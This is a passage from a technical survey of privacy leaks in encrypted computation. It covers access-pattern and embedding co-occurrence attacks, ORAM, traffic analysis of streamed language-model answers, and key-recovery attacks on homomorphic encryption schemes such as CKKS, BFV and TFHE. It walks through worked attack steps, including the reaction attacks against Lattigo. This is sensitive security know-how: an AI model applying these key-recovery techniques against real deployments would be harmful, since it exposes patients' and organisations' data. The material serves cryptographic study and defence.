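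Order-preserving encryption gave weaker protection. If all twelve admission months occur in a column, sorting the twelve distinct ciphertexts reveals which month each one represents. A stronger attack, which combined order with frequency, recovered age, length of stay, severity of illness and three other attributes for at least 80% of the patients in at least 95% of the hospitals.

Columns with few possible values are easy to attack, and a column of free text would be harder. Naveed and colleagues still regard their results as a lower bound, because a real operator would also see the searches. The attack does not work on ciphertexts made with AES-GCM or CKKS. AES-GCM uses a fresh nonce for each encryption and CKKS uses fresh randomness, so two equal readings produce different ciphertexts.

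### Reading records from who fetches them

Encrypting records with fresh randomness hides which ones are equal, but the operator can still see which ones a user retrieves. Islam, Kuzu and Kantarcioglu published the first attack that used these access patterns to work out which keywords people had searched for. Naveed and colleagues cite a later study that found this attack too inaccurate to be useful unless the attacker already knew most of the data. *Improved Leakage Abuse Attacks in Searchable Symmetric Encryption with eBPF Monitoring* (2026) describes later attacks by other researchers that use only repeated searches or the number of documents returned.

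*More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to the databases behind many AI systems. These databases represent each text or image as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and answer a query with the records whose embeddings are closest to it. Records on similar subjects therefore tend to appear in the same answers. The server sees only record numbers, but it can count how often two records appear together.

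Zhang and colleagues give each pair of records a weight, which is the number of queries that returned both records divided by the number that returned at least one. The weight is 1 if the two records always appear together, and 1/4 if four queries returned at least one of them but only one query returned both. An algorithm then sorts the records into groups with high weights between their members. The groups start out unlabeled, so the attacker needs some outside knowledge to tell which is cardiology and which is dermatology.

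After 2,000 queries that returned 100 records each, an attacker who knew the subjects of 1% of the records could label the others with these success rates:

| Data | Categories | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 4 | 84.3% |
| Questions from Yahoo Answers | 10 | 64.9% |
| Medical exam questions | 21 | 47.0% |
| Photographs | 100 | 27.8% |

An attacker who knew only how common each category was did much worse. On the medical questions, this attack labelled 7.3% correctly, less than the 9.6% it would have got by always naming the largest category. The threat therefore depends heavily on whether the operator can identify a few records from other sources. The attack also reveals only the category of a record or query, not its text, although even the fact that a patient's doctor keeps searching for oncology may be sensitive.

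Replacing record numbers with fixed pseudonyms does not help, because the same records still appear together. Changing the pseudonyms regularly weakens the attack considerably, provided the operator cannot link old ones to new ones.

### Oblivious RAM

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides which record a client wants by making every access look alike. In common tree-based designs, the operator stores encrypted blocks of equal size in buckets arranged as a binary tree. The client assigns each record to a random leaf and keeps a private list of these assignments. A record may be in any bucket on the path from the root to its leaf, or in a small buffer that the client keeps.

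Suppose a heart reading is assigned to leaf 5 of 8. The client fetches blocks, including dummies, from every bucket on the path to leaf 5 and picks out the reading. It then assigns the reading to a new random leaf, say leaf 2, and later writes it back, freshly encrypted, to a bucket on the path to leaf 2. The next request for the same reading follows that path. The operator sees two random paths and cannot tell whether the client requested the same record twice, or whether it read or changed a record.

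When the number of records doubles, the tree grows by only one level, so ORAM moves much less data than fetching the whole database for every query. In Opal, with about 524,000 entries, a query moves 11.6 MiB between the disk and the protected hardware, not counting the upkeep of the tree. Loading everything would move 4.5 GiB. For a million users, Kaviani and colleagues estimate infrastructure costs of $1.72 million a year with ORAM and $32 million without it.

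ORAM is still slower than a system that hides nothing. An Opal query takes 2.27 seconds, compared with 2.02 seconds when the disk is unencrypted and the program fetches only what it needs. This 12% overhead is small partly because a language model takes up most of the time in both cases. The relative overhead would be far higher in an application that only looks up records.

ORAM also restricts how programs can search. Every query has to make the same number of accesses, because a number that varied with the query would reveal something about it. Opal therefore keeps its index in protected memory and reads only a fixed number of records from disk.

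The operator still learns when a request arrives and, in Opal, whether it stores or retrieves something. *Aspire* (2026) describes earlier work that also hides timing by mixing real and dummy operations at fixed intervals. The heart sensor already makes its requests at fixed intervals, but a patient who requests an analysis at three in the morning reveals that something may be wrong.

### BEDCrypt's shuffled genome

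*BEDCrypt* (Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses a method with less overhead than ORAM. It answers questions about stretches of a chromosome, such as how much of a gene lies within the regions listed in a database. The database can be sensitive, and so can the choice of gene, since a search for a gene linked to a disease suggests what the researcher is studying.

The user's computer first counts, for every position on the chromosome, the listed positions up to that point. The answer for a gene is the count at its end minus the count at its start, so the user needs only two numbers from the server. The computer cuts this list of counts, and three others like it, into chunks of 8,192 values. It shuffles the chunks into a secret order, encrypts each one homomorphically, and uploads them.

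To fetch a value, the user sends a chunk number and an offset, which is the value's place within the chunk. The server moves that value to the front of the encrypted list, multiplies all the other values by zero, and returns the result. It doesn't see the value or which region of the chromosome the chunk came from.

The server sees which shuffled chunks the user requests, the offsets, any repetitions and the total number of values. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares accept this leakage to avoid the overhead of ORAM, and assume that the server follows the protocol. They warn that repeated or uneven requests may reveal patterns, and suggest periodically reshuffling and re-encrypting the database. Each reshuffle would require repeating the upload, which in their test was 24,420 MB for 10.86 MB of interval files, mainly because the lists contain a value for each of 100 million positions.

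The offsets seem to reveal more than this account suggests. The shuffle moves whole chunks but leaves the order inside each chunk unchanged. A server that knows the length of the chromosome and the layout of the lists can therefore narrow each requested position to about 12,200 of the 100 million. One offset reveals little, but the start and end positions of genes are public, so the server could calculate both offsets for every known gene and compare them with the user's requests. If it can tell which two requests belong together, a wrong gene would match both offsets only about once in 67 million cases. Shuffling the chunks again would not help, because the offsets would stay the same. Rotating the values inside each chunk by a secret amount before encryption would probably remove most of this leak with little extra work.

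### What message sizes and timing reveal

Encryption usually leaves the length of a message visible. This does no harm in MOZAIK, because all encrypted readings have the same length, and so do all results, whether the heartbeat is normal or not. Language models are more exposed because their answers vary in length and most services send them piece by piece as the model produces them. Anyone on the network path, including the operator, can record the size and timing of each piece.

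Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, measured how much encrypted traffic reveals. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten models, 100 times each, and recorded the encrypted traffic of the 60,000 exchanges. The prompts fell into six categories, including summaries, programming and mathematics. A classifier that saw only the size, direction and timing of packets identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. Using only the traffic from the answers, it identified the category of prompts it had not been trained on 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It most often confused programming with mathematics.

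These conditions favoured the attacker, who knew all the possible models and categories and could tell where each exchange began and ended. Pouryousef and colleagues also ran the models on their own server. But McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, found a similar leak in 28 commercial models. They trained classifiers to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from unrelated questions. For 17 of the models, they project that an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20% of such conversations without a false alarm, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about the topic.

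McDonald and Bar Or tested adding random padding, sending several tokens together, and inserting dummy packets. Each defence made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. Grouping tokens helps because an observer then learns only the combined length of the tokens in a packet, as *NetEcho* (2025) explains.

Running the model under FHE would not remove this leak. In Cerium, Jayashankar and colleagues leave metadata such as the number of generated tokens unprotected. A service could hide an answer's length by always producing the maximum number of tokens, but the server would then have to run the full encrypted computation for every unneeded token.

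## Can decrypted results reveal the secret key?

Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, showed that decrypted results can reveal the secret key in CKKS, the scheme in MOZAIK's FHE version. An attacker who only observes can recover the key, sometimes from a single decrypted result, even if the server runs the agreed computation and nobody alters a ciphertext. This would be more serious than the leaks from message sizes and timing, which expose facts about individual requests, because the key would expose every record the user has ever encrypted with it.

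### Solving for the key

The toy ciphertext (123, 163) encrypts 3 with an error of 2, and decrypting it with the key s = 7 gives 302 before rounding. An exact scheme then rounds and returns 3. CKKS skips the rounding, so it would return 3.02.

Anyone who holds the ciphertext and sees 3.02 can turn it back into 302 and subtract it from the second number of the ciphertext:

163 − 302 = −139 = 861 (mod 1000)

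The subtraction removes both the message and the error, so 861 must be a·s, which gives 123·s = 861 (mod 1000). The attacker multiplies both sides by 187, because 123·187 = 23,001, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 1000. The left side becomes s and the right side becomes 161,007, which leaves a remainder of 7, so the key is 7.

With the rounded answer, the attacker would subtract 300, get 863, and compute the wrong key, 381. The error protects the key only while the error is secret, and every decrypted CKKS result includes it.

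Computing on the encrypted data first does not protect the key. The server's encrypted sum of 3 and 2 was (579, 554), which decrypts to 501 before rounding. Subtracting 501 from 554 gives 53, and solving 579·s = 53 (mod 1000) again gives the secret key, 7.

In real CKKS, the key is a polynomial with thousands of coefficients. A single ciphertext supplies one equation for each coefficient, so one decrypted result is usually enough to recover the key. The main complication is that the attacker has to convert the list of real numbers the user sees back into the polynomial that decryption produced. Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can spoil this conversion.

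Li and Micciancio tried the attack on four open-source libraries, HEAAN, PALISADE, SEAL and HElib, and in most settings recovered the key every time. They had each library compute the variance of 32,768 encrypted numbers and approximate the logistic and exponential functions, with 100 runs per setting. A run took between a few seconds and a minute, mostly spent generating keys and encrypting data. The keys had 65,536 coefficients, for a nominal security level well above 256 bits, but a longer key only means more equations for the attacker to solve. The attack failed at extreme settings, where the encrypted numbers were very large. For those cases they describe a second attack that tolerates conversion errors, but they did not run it.

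### Who holds both the ciphertext and the result?

The attacker needs both the ciphertext and its decryption, so the attack cannot work if only the key holder ever sees the results. In MOZAIK, for example, only the patient's browser decrypts the scores.

The patient could accidentally undo this protection, for instance by saving the exact scores in a health record run by the same cloud company. Telling the company only that the beat was normal would reveal far less, because the attack as tested used all the decrypted numbers at full precision.

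Medical research is more exposed. Li and Micciancio describe hospitals that encrypt their patient records under a common public key and upload them to a cloud. An investigator, perhaps at one of the hospitals, asks for an average. The cloud computes it, and a third party with the secret key decrypts it for the investigator. Together with the ciphertext, even an average may be enough to recover the key and read every hospital's records. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure*, written by the developers of the library's predecessor, PALISADE, gives a similar warning about data owners who train a model together under one key. Any of them who receives the finished model may be able to decrypt the others' data.

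Some cryptographers doubted that this matters much, since a client with confidential data has little reason to publish the results. *Attacks Against the CPA-D Security of Exact FHE Schemes* (Stehlé, 2024) gives two cases where others can still learn something about them. In "threshold" FHE, several clients each hold part of the key, decrypt together, and all see the result. In the other case, a client who gets a strange answer may ask the server to try again, which reveals to the server that the result was wrong.

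Designers can also limit what recipients see. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) describes a system in which organizations jointly build a text or image classifier that exists only in encrypted form. The server picks the highest-scoring label under encryption, so the scores stay hidden, and only the organization that sent the query can decrypt the label. This is slow, with one query taking between 7 and 29 minutes on a single processor core.

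### IND-CPA-D

The attack is consistent with the proof that CKKS is IND-CPA secure, because the IND-CPA definition assumes the attacker never sees a decryption. Li and Micciancio therefore proposed a stronger definition, IND-CPA-D, where the D stands for decryption.

As before, a referee secretly tosses a coin. The attacker may then make three kinds of request, as often as it likes:

- **Encryption.** The attacker names two messages. The referee encrypts the first or the second, depending on the coin, and hands over the ciphertext.
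- **Evaluation.** The attacker names a function and some of the ciphertexts it has received. The referee applies the function and hands over the new ciphertext.
- **Decryption.** The attacker names one of these ciphertexts. The referee decrypts it, but only if the correct result is the same whichever way the coin fell.

The attacker wins by guessing the coin flip correctly. Without the condition on decryption, it could easily win by requesting an encryption of either 0 or 1, depending on the coin, and then asking for the result to be decrypted. The attacker can never submit a ciphertext it made itself, so this definition doesn't cover attacks that use forged ciphertexts.

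If a scheme always decrypts exactly, a decryption request gives the attacker no new information, because the attacker chose the messages and the function and can calculate the answer itself. With CKKS, the referee's answer also contains the error. The attacker can submit 3 as both messages, request a decryption, use the result to solve for the key, and then decrypt everything else.

A scheme fails this test if an attacker can guess the coin even a little too often, which can happen without the attacker recovering the whole key. Researchers therefore also use a weaker notion, KR-D security, which requires only that the same attacker cannot recover the key.

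### Noise flooding and what it costs

The standard defence is noise flooding. Before releasing a result, the key holder's software adds fresh random noise that is much larger than the error. If it adds −37 to 302, the recipient sees 2.65 instead of 3.02. The attacker's subtraction then gives 898, which leads to the wrong key, 926.

Adding a little noise is not enough. If the software draws new noise every time, an attacker who obtains many decryptions of the same ciphertext can average it away. The error can also expose the data without revealing the key. Stehlé gives the example of a function that adds the squares of some encrypted numbers and subtracts the squares of equally many others. The answer is 0 whether the numbers are all 0 or all 1, but the error is larger when they are all 1, because multiplication errors grow with the messages. If the added noise is too small, an attacker can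 tell from the spread of the results which set the server used.

Li, Micciancio and colleagues (2022), in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, calculated how much noise is enough to prove IND-CPA-D security. At the usual security level of 128 bits, the noise has to be roughly 2^75 times the largest error the computation could produce. They argue that 64 bits is reasonable for this part of the protection, which lowers the figure to about 2^45. The usual level includes a margin for faster computers and better algorithms, but neither would help an attacker see through random noise. They also proved that substantially less noise would leave CKKS open to an attack on IND-CPA-D.

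Every doubling of the noise removes one binary digit of precision from the result, so 45 doublings remove between 13 and 14 decimal digits. A system can make up for this by computing at higher precision, but that requires larger parameters and more time. Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Security of Approximate FHE with Noise-Flooding Countermeasures*, put the remaining precision at 8 or 16 binary digits for reasonable parameters. Eight binary digits distinguish 256 levels. That may be enough to pick the most likely of five heartbeat classes, but it is poor for a statistical calculation that needs accurate intermediate results.

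Bergamaschi and colleagues looked for a compromise that loses less precision. They assume that every computation starts from fresh, independent ciphertexts and that nobody chooses the inputs to inflate the error. The added noise can then be scaled to the typical error instead of the largest possible one. Noise equal to the typical error removes only one binary digit of precision, but each released result makes the key somewhat easier to find. They estimate how much easier for different amounts of noise and numbers of decryptions, so that an operator can decide when to change keys, but they deliberately don't recommend a particular amount of noise.

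Ogilvie (2025), in *IND-CPA-D and KR-D Security With Reduced Noise from the HintLWE Problem*, found that security proofs can work with much less added noise than before. After a multiplication, CKKS usually "rescales" the ciphertext by dividing it by a scaling factor and rounding. The rounding adds an error that outweighs the rest in many practical settings. A released result then amounts to a noisy hint about the key. HintLWE is the learning-with-errors problem with such hints included, and Ogilvie uses a proof that ties its difficulty to that of the original problem. In many practical settings, losing as few as two more binary digits of precision is enough for KR-D security, which prevents an observer from recovering the key but is weaker than IND-CPA-D.

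### Underestimating the error

Noise flooding depends on a good estimate of the error. When Li and Micciancio told the library developers about their attack in October 2020, some added warnings and others added noise. OpenFHE later adopted the formula from the 2022 proof, but applied it to a typical error instead of the largest possible one. *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures* (Guo, Nabokov and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that exploits this choice to recover the secret key.

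The attack uses the difference between adding many independent ciphertexts and adding one ciphertext to itself many times. Independent errors can be positive or negative, so they partly cancel, and the total error grows with the square root of the number of ciphertexts. The sum of 10,000 independent ciphertexts typically has 100 times the error of one. If the server instead adds 10,000 copies of the same ciphertext, the errors are identical and don't cancel, so the total error is 10,000 times that of one.

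The attacker encrypts a 0 and doubles the ciphertext 57 times. This adds up 2^57 copies of it, so the error grows by a factor of 2^57. The client expects the error to grow only by the square root of that factor, about 380 million. Following OpenFHE's formula, it adds noise about 113,500 times as large as this expected error and releases the result. The attacker divides the result by 2^57, which restores the original error and shrinks the added noise to about 0.1. The original errors are whole numbers, so rounding gives their exact values, and the attacker can solve for the key as before.

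Guo and colleagues recovered the key in all 100 of their runs, each time from a single decrypted result. Preparing the ciphertext took 2.7 seconds, and calculating the key took about a minute. They had to compile OpenFHE with an option for 128-bit arithmetic because the default 64-bit version could not hold such large errors. In a second experiment, the client estimated the error for adding 15 copies, but the attacker added 2^45 copies.

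The attack failed against HElib, which keeps track of the largest possible error. HElib's documentation suggests a function that lets users lower this bound after experiments, which could reopen the weakness. HElib also derives its noise from the ciphertext, so decrypting the same ciphertext twice gives the same result, and an attacker can't average the noise away. Guo and colleagues got around this by requesting decryptions of the ciphertext, then of two copies added together, then three, and so on. Each result has new noise but contains a known multiple of the same error. If HElib's error bound is correct, recovering a key this way would take millions of decryptions.

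In *Application-Aware Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) replied that the attacks misuse OpenFHE by estimating the error for one computation and then running another. Three of the four also co-wrote the paper that introduced the library. The experiment with 15 copies fits their description. The main experiment is harder to classify, because Guo and colleagues say they applied the same function in both steps. The two sides seem to disagree about whether adding many independent ciphertexts is the same computation as adding one ciphertext many times.

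Alexandru and colleagues concede that the attacks follow the rules of IND-CPA-D, which lets the attacker choose any function. They consider those rules too broad for practice, because covering every function often requires impractically large parameters. They propose an application-aware definition instead. The user first declares what the application will compute, the parameters are set for that computation, and the security guarantee covers only computations that match the declaration.

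This is a sensible way to choose parameters when an honest party picks the computation, and it avoids the overhead of supporting functions that nobody will run. But plain FHE does not check that the server runs only the declared computation, so the application-aware guarantee still relies on a semi-honest server. A server that runs 2^45 additions where the client expected 15 violates the protocol, even though each addition is a legitimate homomorphic operation.

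### Wrong answers from exact schemes

Exact schemes such as BFV, BGV and TFHE round the error away, and Li and Micciancio considered them safe without further protection. That holds only if decryption is always correct, since a wrong result reveals something about the error.

In the toy scheme, the sum of 24 copies of (123, 163) decrypts to 248 modulo 1000 before rounding. This rounds to 2, the correct last digit of 24·3 = 72. With 26 copies, decryption returns 9 instead of 8. An attacker who knows that the message was 3 learns from the first result that 24 times the error is below 50, and from the second that 26 times the error is at least 50. The only whole number that fits both is 2. Subtracting the encoded message, 300, and this error from 163 again gives 861 modulo 1000, which reveals the key.

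An attacker can find the error even more quickly by adding up 100 copies of an encrypted 0. If the error in each copy is 2, the total error is 200. Decryption divides this by the scaling factor, 100, and returns 2 as the message, which is the original error.

Stehlé and four colleagues did the same to OpenFHE's version of BFV. The scaling factor was about 2^44, so they doubled an encrypted 0 forty-four times, and decryption returned the original error. The attack is almost instantaneous because it uses only additions. OpenFHE's estimated probability of a decryption failure was about 2^-227. The estimate was wrong because it assumed that 44 additions multiply the error by 44, although 44 doublings multiply it by 2^44. Checri, Sirdey and colleagues (2024) independently found key-recovery attacks on the basic forms of BFV, BGV and TFHE in *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold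 FHE schemes*.

Other attacks rely on failures that happen by chance. According to Stehlé, most libraries accept a failure probability between 2^-15 and 2^-50, because a lower one would make them slower. In TFHE, bootstrapping includes a step called modulus switching, which converts the ciphertext to a smaller modulus and rounds it. The server does the rounding, so it knows every rounding error. How much these errors add to the total error depends on the key. Each time a computation fails, the attacker learns that these particular rounding errors and the key together pushed the total error over the limit.

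In simulations for TFHE-rs, a library from the company Zama, 256 failures were enough to find the key. At the library's default failure probability of 2^-40, collecting them would take about 65,000 years on one processor, but other parameter sets fail far more often. The attacker doesn't need to see the decrypted results, only to know which of them were wrong. For this reason, Stehlé calls the situation "arguably worse" for exact schemes than for CKKS.

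The obvious remedy is to make failures so rare that nobody will ever see one. Zama's *Drifting Towards Better Error Probabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption* describes new ways of switching the modulus that make failures less likely without noticeably slowing the computation. Bootstrapping in CKKS can also fail, and in OpenFHE the probability was between 2^-22 and 2^-57. These failures have two causes. According to a reply in the OpenFHE forum thread *How to compute the decryption error probability in CKKS*, a mode available since version 1.4.0 lowers the probability of failure from one of them to below 2^-128. The other cause is the error that builds up during the computation, and for some newer kinds of bootstrapping there is still no complete tool for estimating it.

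Making failures rare does not always protect the key. Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025), in *IND-CPA-D of Relaxed Functional Bootstrapping*, studied a form of bootstrapping that is much faster because it relaxes the usual guarantees. Even when the failure probability was negligible, they recovered the key from every existing version within 10 minutes, and from some within one minute. They also redesigned modulus switching to stop all known attacks based on its rounding errors, with essentially no loss of speed. Unlike the noise that CKKS needs, this protection has almost no drawbacks, so there is little reason to leave it out.

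### Noise fitted to each ciphertext

The decryption software holds the secret key, so it can estimate the error in the ciphertext it is decrypting. It could then add just enough noise to hide that error, instead of enough to hide the worst-case error. PALISADE's developers devised a way to estimate the error, and OpenFHE supports a version of CKKS, called DE-CKKS, that uses this approach.

The amount of noise now depends on the hidden error, so an observer may learn about one from the other. Li and colleagues showed in 2022 that CKKS with this kind of noise does not meet IND-CPA-D, but at the time they could recover complete keys only from schemes they had constructed for the purpose.

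Checri, Clet and colleagues (2026), in *Impossibility of CPAD security for a class of FHE schemes*, recovered the full key from DE-CKKS itself within hours on an average laptop. They responsibly disclosed the problem, but the May 2026 version of their paper still lists DE-CKKS as supported in OpenFHE. Users who share decrypted results should therefore avoid this mode.

Their more general result is that no scheme can be IND-CPA-D secure if the server adds messages by adding ciphertexts, as in the toy example. This covers the basic forms of BFV, BGV, CKKS and TFHE whenever they allow additions without bootstrapping immediately afterwards. For these schemes, any attack that relies on forged ciphertexts can also be converted into one that uses only honestly made ones. The result seems compatible with the 2022 proof for noise flooding, which concerns a modified CKKS whose noise grows with a public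 bound on the error. But it means that better parameters alone cannot repair a basic scheme, so the system has to restrict what the server may compute or change how decryption works.

### Protections left off in practice

A program may leave noise flooding off even when its library offers it. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) presents two packages that make OpenFHE available in R, a programming language widely used by statisticians. One example fits a survival model to data from 235 lymphoma patients, divided among three sites. Each site encrypts a summary of its own patients with CKKS, and an aggregator adds the summaries and obtains the decrypted total. They repeat this for every set of model coefficients that the fitting procedure tries.

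The examples use OpenFHE's default mode, which has no noise flooding, and Narasimhan explicitly claims no IND-CPA-D security for them. To turn the protection on, the user has to select the noise-flooding mode, run a separate pass to estimate the error, and generate new keys for the actual computation. The packages use OpenFHE 1.5.1, which also lacks the application-aware framework that would check whether a computation matches its declaration.

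In the simpler version of the example, the missing noise makes no difference to the aggregator because it already holds the secret key and could decrypt each site's summary directly. In the threshold version, the three sites each hold part of the key so that the aggregator can't decrypt the summaries alone. But the aggregator still receives both the encrypted totals and their decrypted values, which is the situation that IND-CPA-D describes. Narasimhan reports no attack on the packages, and the published examples run all the parties inside one program, so no real site depends on them for protection. For real deployments where someone sees both the ciphertexts and the results, he advises following OpenFHE's guidance on noise flooding for the exact computation and number of queries.

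## Can a cloud that breaks the protocol recover the key?

A cloud that breaks the protocol can recover the key if the client's behaviour shows which results it accepts. The attacks behind IND-CPA-D use only ciphertexts produced by honest encryption and computation. A malicious server can instead send any ciphertext it chooses, and the client's software will decrypt it. If the server sees the decrypted result, it may need only one well-chosen ciphertext to obtain the key. If it sees only whether the client accepts the result or asks again, it typically needs a few thousand.

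### Decryption on request

Cryptographers usually require ordinary encryption to be secure against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks (IND-CCA2). The game is the same as for IND-CPA, except that the attacker may also ask the referee to decrypt any ciphertext other than the target, both before and after receiving the target.

No homomorphic scheme can meet this definition. Suppose the attacker names 3 and 5, and the referee hands over the toy ciphertext (123, 163). The attacker uses malleability to add 1 to the message and asks for the decryption of the result, (123, 263). The referee has to reply with 4, which shows that the original message was 3. The attack needs only the ability to add a known number to an encrypted one, so longer keys would not help. Loftus, May and colleagues described this limit as well known in *On CCA-Secure Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2010), a year after Gentry's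 first scheme.

A weaker notion, IND-CCA1, allows decryption requests only before the attacker receives its target. The attacker cannot submit a modified target, but it can still use the earlier requests to get the key. In the toy scheme, it submits (900, 0), which decrypts to 0 − 900·7 = −6300. This is 700 modulo 1000 and rounds to 7, the key. According to a reply in the OpenFHE forum thread *CCA attack resistance of the CKKS scheme*, a single request of this kind also returns the whole key in CKKS.

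A client could refuse such odd-looking ciphertexts. Viand and colleagues point out that evaluation keys are harder to filter out, because they encrypt functions of the secret key and look like any other ciphertext. In BGV, for example, one encrypts the square of the key. Bootstrapping also requires the client to publish encrypted key material, so no scheme that uses bootstrapping can be IND-CCA1 secure. *On the IND-CCA1 Security of FHE Schemes* (2022) therefore examined the simpler underlying schemes, without bootstrapping, and found that none proposed by then was IND-CCA1 secure either.

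### Weaker guarantees that remain possible

Theorists have constructed homomorphic encryption schemes that achieve IND-CCA1. The earlier ones relied on an idealized hash function or on assumptions that are hard to test. The scheme of Yang, Yu and Susilo (2026) needs only the kind of assumption that FHE already rests on, and it achieves slightly more than IND-CCA1. It is "1-hop", so the server can compute on fresh ciphertexts but can't compute further on the results. However, Brzuska, Canard and colleagues (2025), in *Relations Among New CCA Security Notions for Approximate FHE*, call the schemes that people actually use (BFV, BGV, CKKS and TFHE) "trivially CCA1 insecure".

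Another approach is to restrict what the client decrypts. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Beyond IND-CCA1 Security* (2024), Manulis and Nguyen proposed vCCA, a security notion that requires every computed ciphertext to be linked to the original ciphertexts that went into it. The referee can then keep answering decryption requests after the attacker has received its target, refusing only those that depend on the target. In their slides, *FHE Beyond IND-CCA1 Security*, they describe vCCA as the strongest notion known to be achievable for FHE and say it allows bootstrapping. The original definition assumed exact decryption, which excluded CKKS, so Canard, Fontaine and colleagues (2024) developed a variant for approximate schemes.

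These definitions matter because it is easy to overestimate what an added protection achieves. In *What Have SNARGs Ever Done for FHE?*, Walter notes that attaching a proof of correct computation to an FHE scheme does not by itself provide IND-CCA1 security, and he defines a separate notion for the input privacy that such proofs do provide. IND-CCA1 is also limited, because it lets the attacker request decryptions only before receiving the ciphertext it must break. Loftus and colleagues showed that a scheme can satisfy IND-CCA1 and still fail against an attacker who later learns only whether ciphertexts are valid.

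### One bit per result

Most clients would never send decrypted results back to the server, but many would complain about a bad one. The client can't recompute the answer, so its software checks whether the answer is plausible. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (Bian, Choe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a client that receives a classifier's scores, finds one outside the possible range, and requests the analysis again.

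*vr2FHE*, by Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, describes a bank that searches an encrypted database. The server returns the matching rows and an encrypted count of them, and the bank's software repeats the query if the count is wrong. A customer who pays only for correct results has another reason to ask for a free repeat.

An attack that exploits this signal is called a reaction attack. Such attacks are older than FHE. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher used one against RSA by observing whether a server accepted the format of altered messages.

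Suppose the digit in the toy scheme counts irregular beats in a short recording, and the patient's software expects a number from 0 to 4. The server holds (123, 163), which encrypts a 3. It guesses a value u for the key, picks a number t, and returns (a + t, b + u·t). The patient's software then computes

(b + u·t) − (a + t)·s = (b − a·s) + t·(u − s) (mod 1000)

If the guess is right, the last term is zero and the result stays the same. With t = 400 and the guess 7, the server sends (523, 963), which decrypts to 302. The software reads this as 3 and accepts it. With the guess 6, the server sends (523, 563), which decrypts to 902. The software reads this as 9 and asks for a new computation, which reveals to the server's operator that the key is not 6.

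Some wrong guesses pass the test. For example, the guess 9 gives 102, which rounds to 1, an acceptable result. The server can repeat the test with t = 300, which gives 902 for the guess 9 and still 302 for the correct guess.

This works only because the toy key has a thousand possible values. In CKKS, a key often consists of 4,096 or more coefficients, each −1, 0 or 1. With 4,096 coefficients there are 3^4096 possible keys (a 1,955-digit number), too many for any server to test one at a time.

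### Testing one coefficient at a time

The server can guess the key one entry at a time. In schemes such as TFHE, the first part of a ciphertext is a list of numbers, one for each entry of the key. For example, if the key has two entries, 1 and 0, the device might pick 123 and 456. Encrypting a 3 with the error 2 then gives b = 123·1 + 456·0 + 302 = 425.

The server adds 400 to the first number only. Decryption gives 425 − 523 = −98, or 902 modulo 1000, and the client rejects the result. If the server adds 400 to the second number instead, the change is multiplied by the key entry 0, so the result is still 302 and the client accepts it. The server has learned that the first key entry is not 0 and the second one is.

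An entry of −1 would also cause a rejection, by turning 302 into 702. To distinguish 1 from −1, the server adds 300 to both the number being tested and b. The result stays at 302 if the entry is 1 and becomes 902 if it is −1. The server therefore needs only two requests per entry, and doubling the length of the key only doubles the work.

Chaturvedi and colleagues used this principle against TFHE and a related scheme, FHEW. They recovered all five TFHE keys they tried. Each key had 630 entries and took between 4,502 and 4,654 requests and less than two minutes to recover. Their version adds just enough to reach the point where decryption can go wrong. Whether it does depends on the sign of the unknown error, so they had to try each entry on several ciphertexts.

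CKKS is harder to attack in this way because both parts of a ciphertext are polynomials. If the server changes one coefficient of the first polynomial, multiplication by the key spreads the change over the whole result. The client also checks the decoded numbers, each of which depends on all the coefficients.

Bian and colleagues get around this with operations that the server can already perform:

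1. The server starts from the public encryption key, which is itself an encryption of 0. In the toy scheme this could be (123, 863). Subtracting the scaling factor, 100, from the first number gives (23, 863), which decrypts to 702 and rounds to 7. The server has made an encryption of the secret key without knowing the key.
2. It applies "coefficient-to-slot", a standard step in CKKS bootstrapping. This moves every coefficient of the encrypted polynomial into its own entry of an encrypted list.
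3. It multiplies the entry it wants to test by 4 and all the others by 0. The chosen entry now contains 0, 4 or −4.
4. It adds a fresh encryption of zeros, which leaves the contents almost unchanged but makes the ciphertext look new, and sends the result to the client.

A client that expects numbers between −1 and 1 accepts this only if the tested coefficient is 0. For each nonzero coefficient, the server sends a second ciphertext with 4 subtracted from the entry. The entry is then 0 if the coefficient is 1, and −8 if it is −1.

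### Results on CKKS

Bian and colleagues ran the attack on Lattigo, an open-source CKKS library, with five sets of parameters. They recovered the complete key in all 160 runs, with no misleading answers in more than three million requests. They also succeeded in 515 runs with other kinds of keys.

With 4,096 coefficients, the attack took about 6,800 responses and 30 seconds on one processor thread. With 16,384 coefficients, it took 27,300 responses and 8.4 minutes. With 65,536, it took 109,000 responses, and 142 minutes in the faster of the two settings tested.

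These numbers are close to the minimum. Each response has two possible values, so T responses can distinguish at most 2^T keys. To single out one of 3^N keys, the server needs at least N·log₂3 responses, or about 1.585 for each coefficient. For 4,096 coefficients, this comes to 6,492, and the attack used only 5% more. (The bound counts only what the server learns from the responses, and ignores anything it could work out from the public key.)

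Some systems use keys with few non-zero coefficients to make bootstrapping faster, and the server can recover these keys with far fewer responses. It can test many coefficients together by multiplying all their entries by 4. If the client accepts, all of those coefficients are 0. If the client rejects, the server splits the group in half and tests each half. Repeating this finds the positions of the non-zero coefficients, and the server then calculates their signs from the public key without contacting the client.

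For a key with 4,096 coefficients, 32 of them non-zero, the attack used 338 responses, and calculating the signs took 0.4 seconds. For a key with 65,536 coefficients, 128 of them non-zero, it used 1,801 responses. Calculating the signs for this larger key takes about 25 minutes.

### What the server needs

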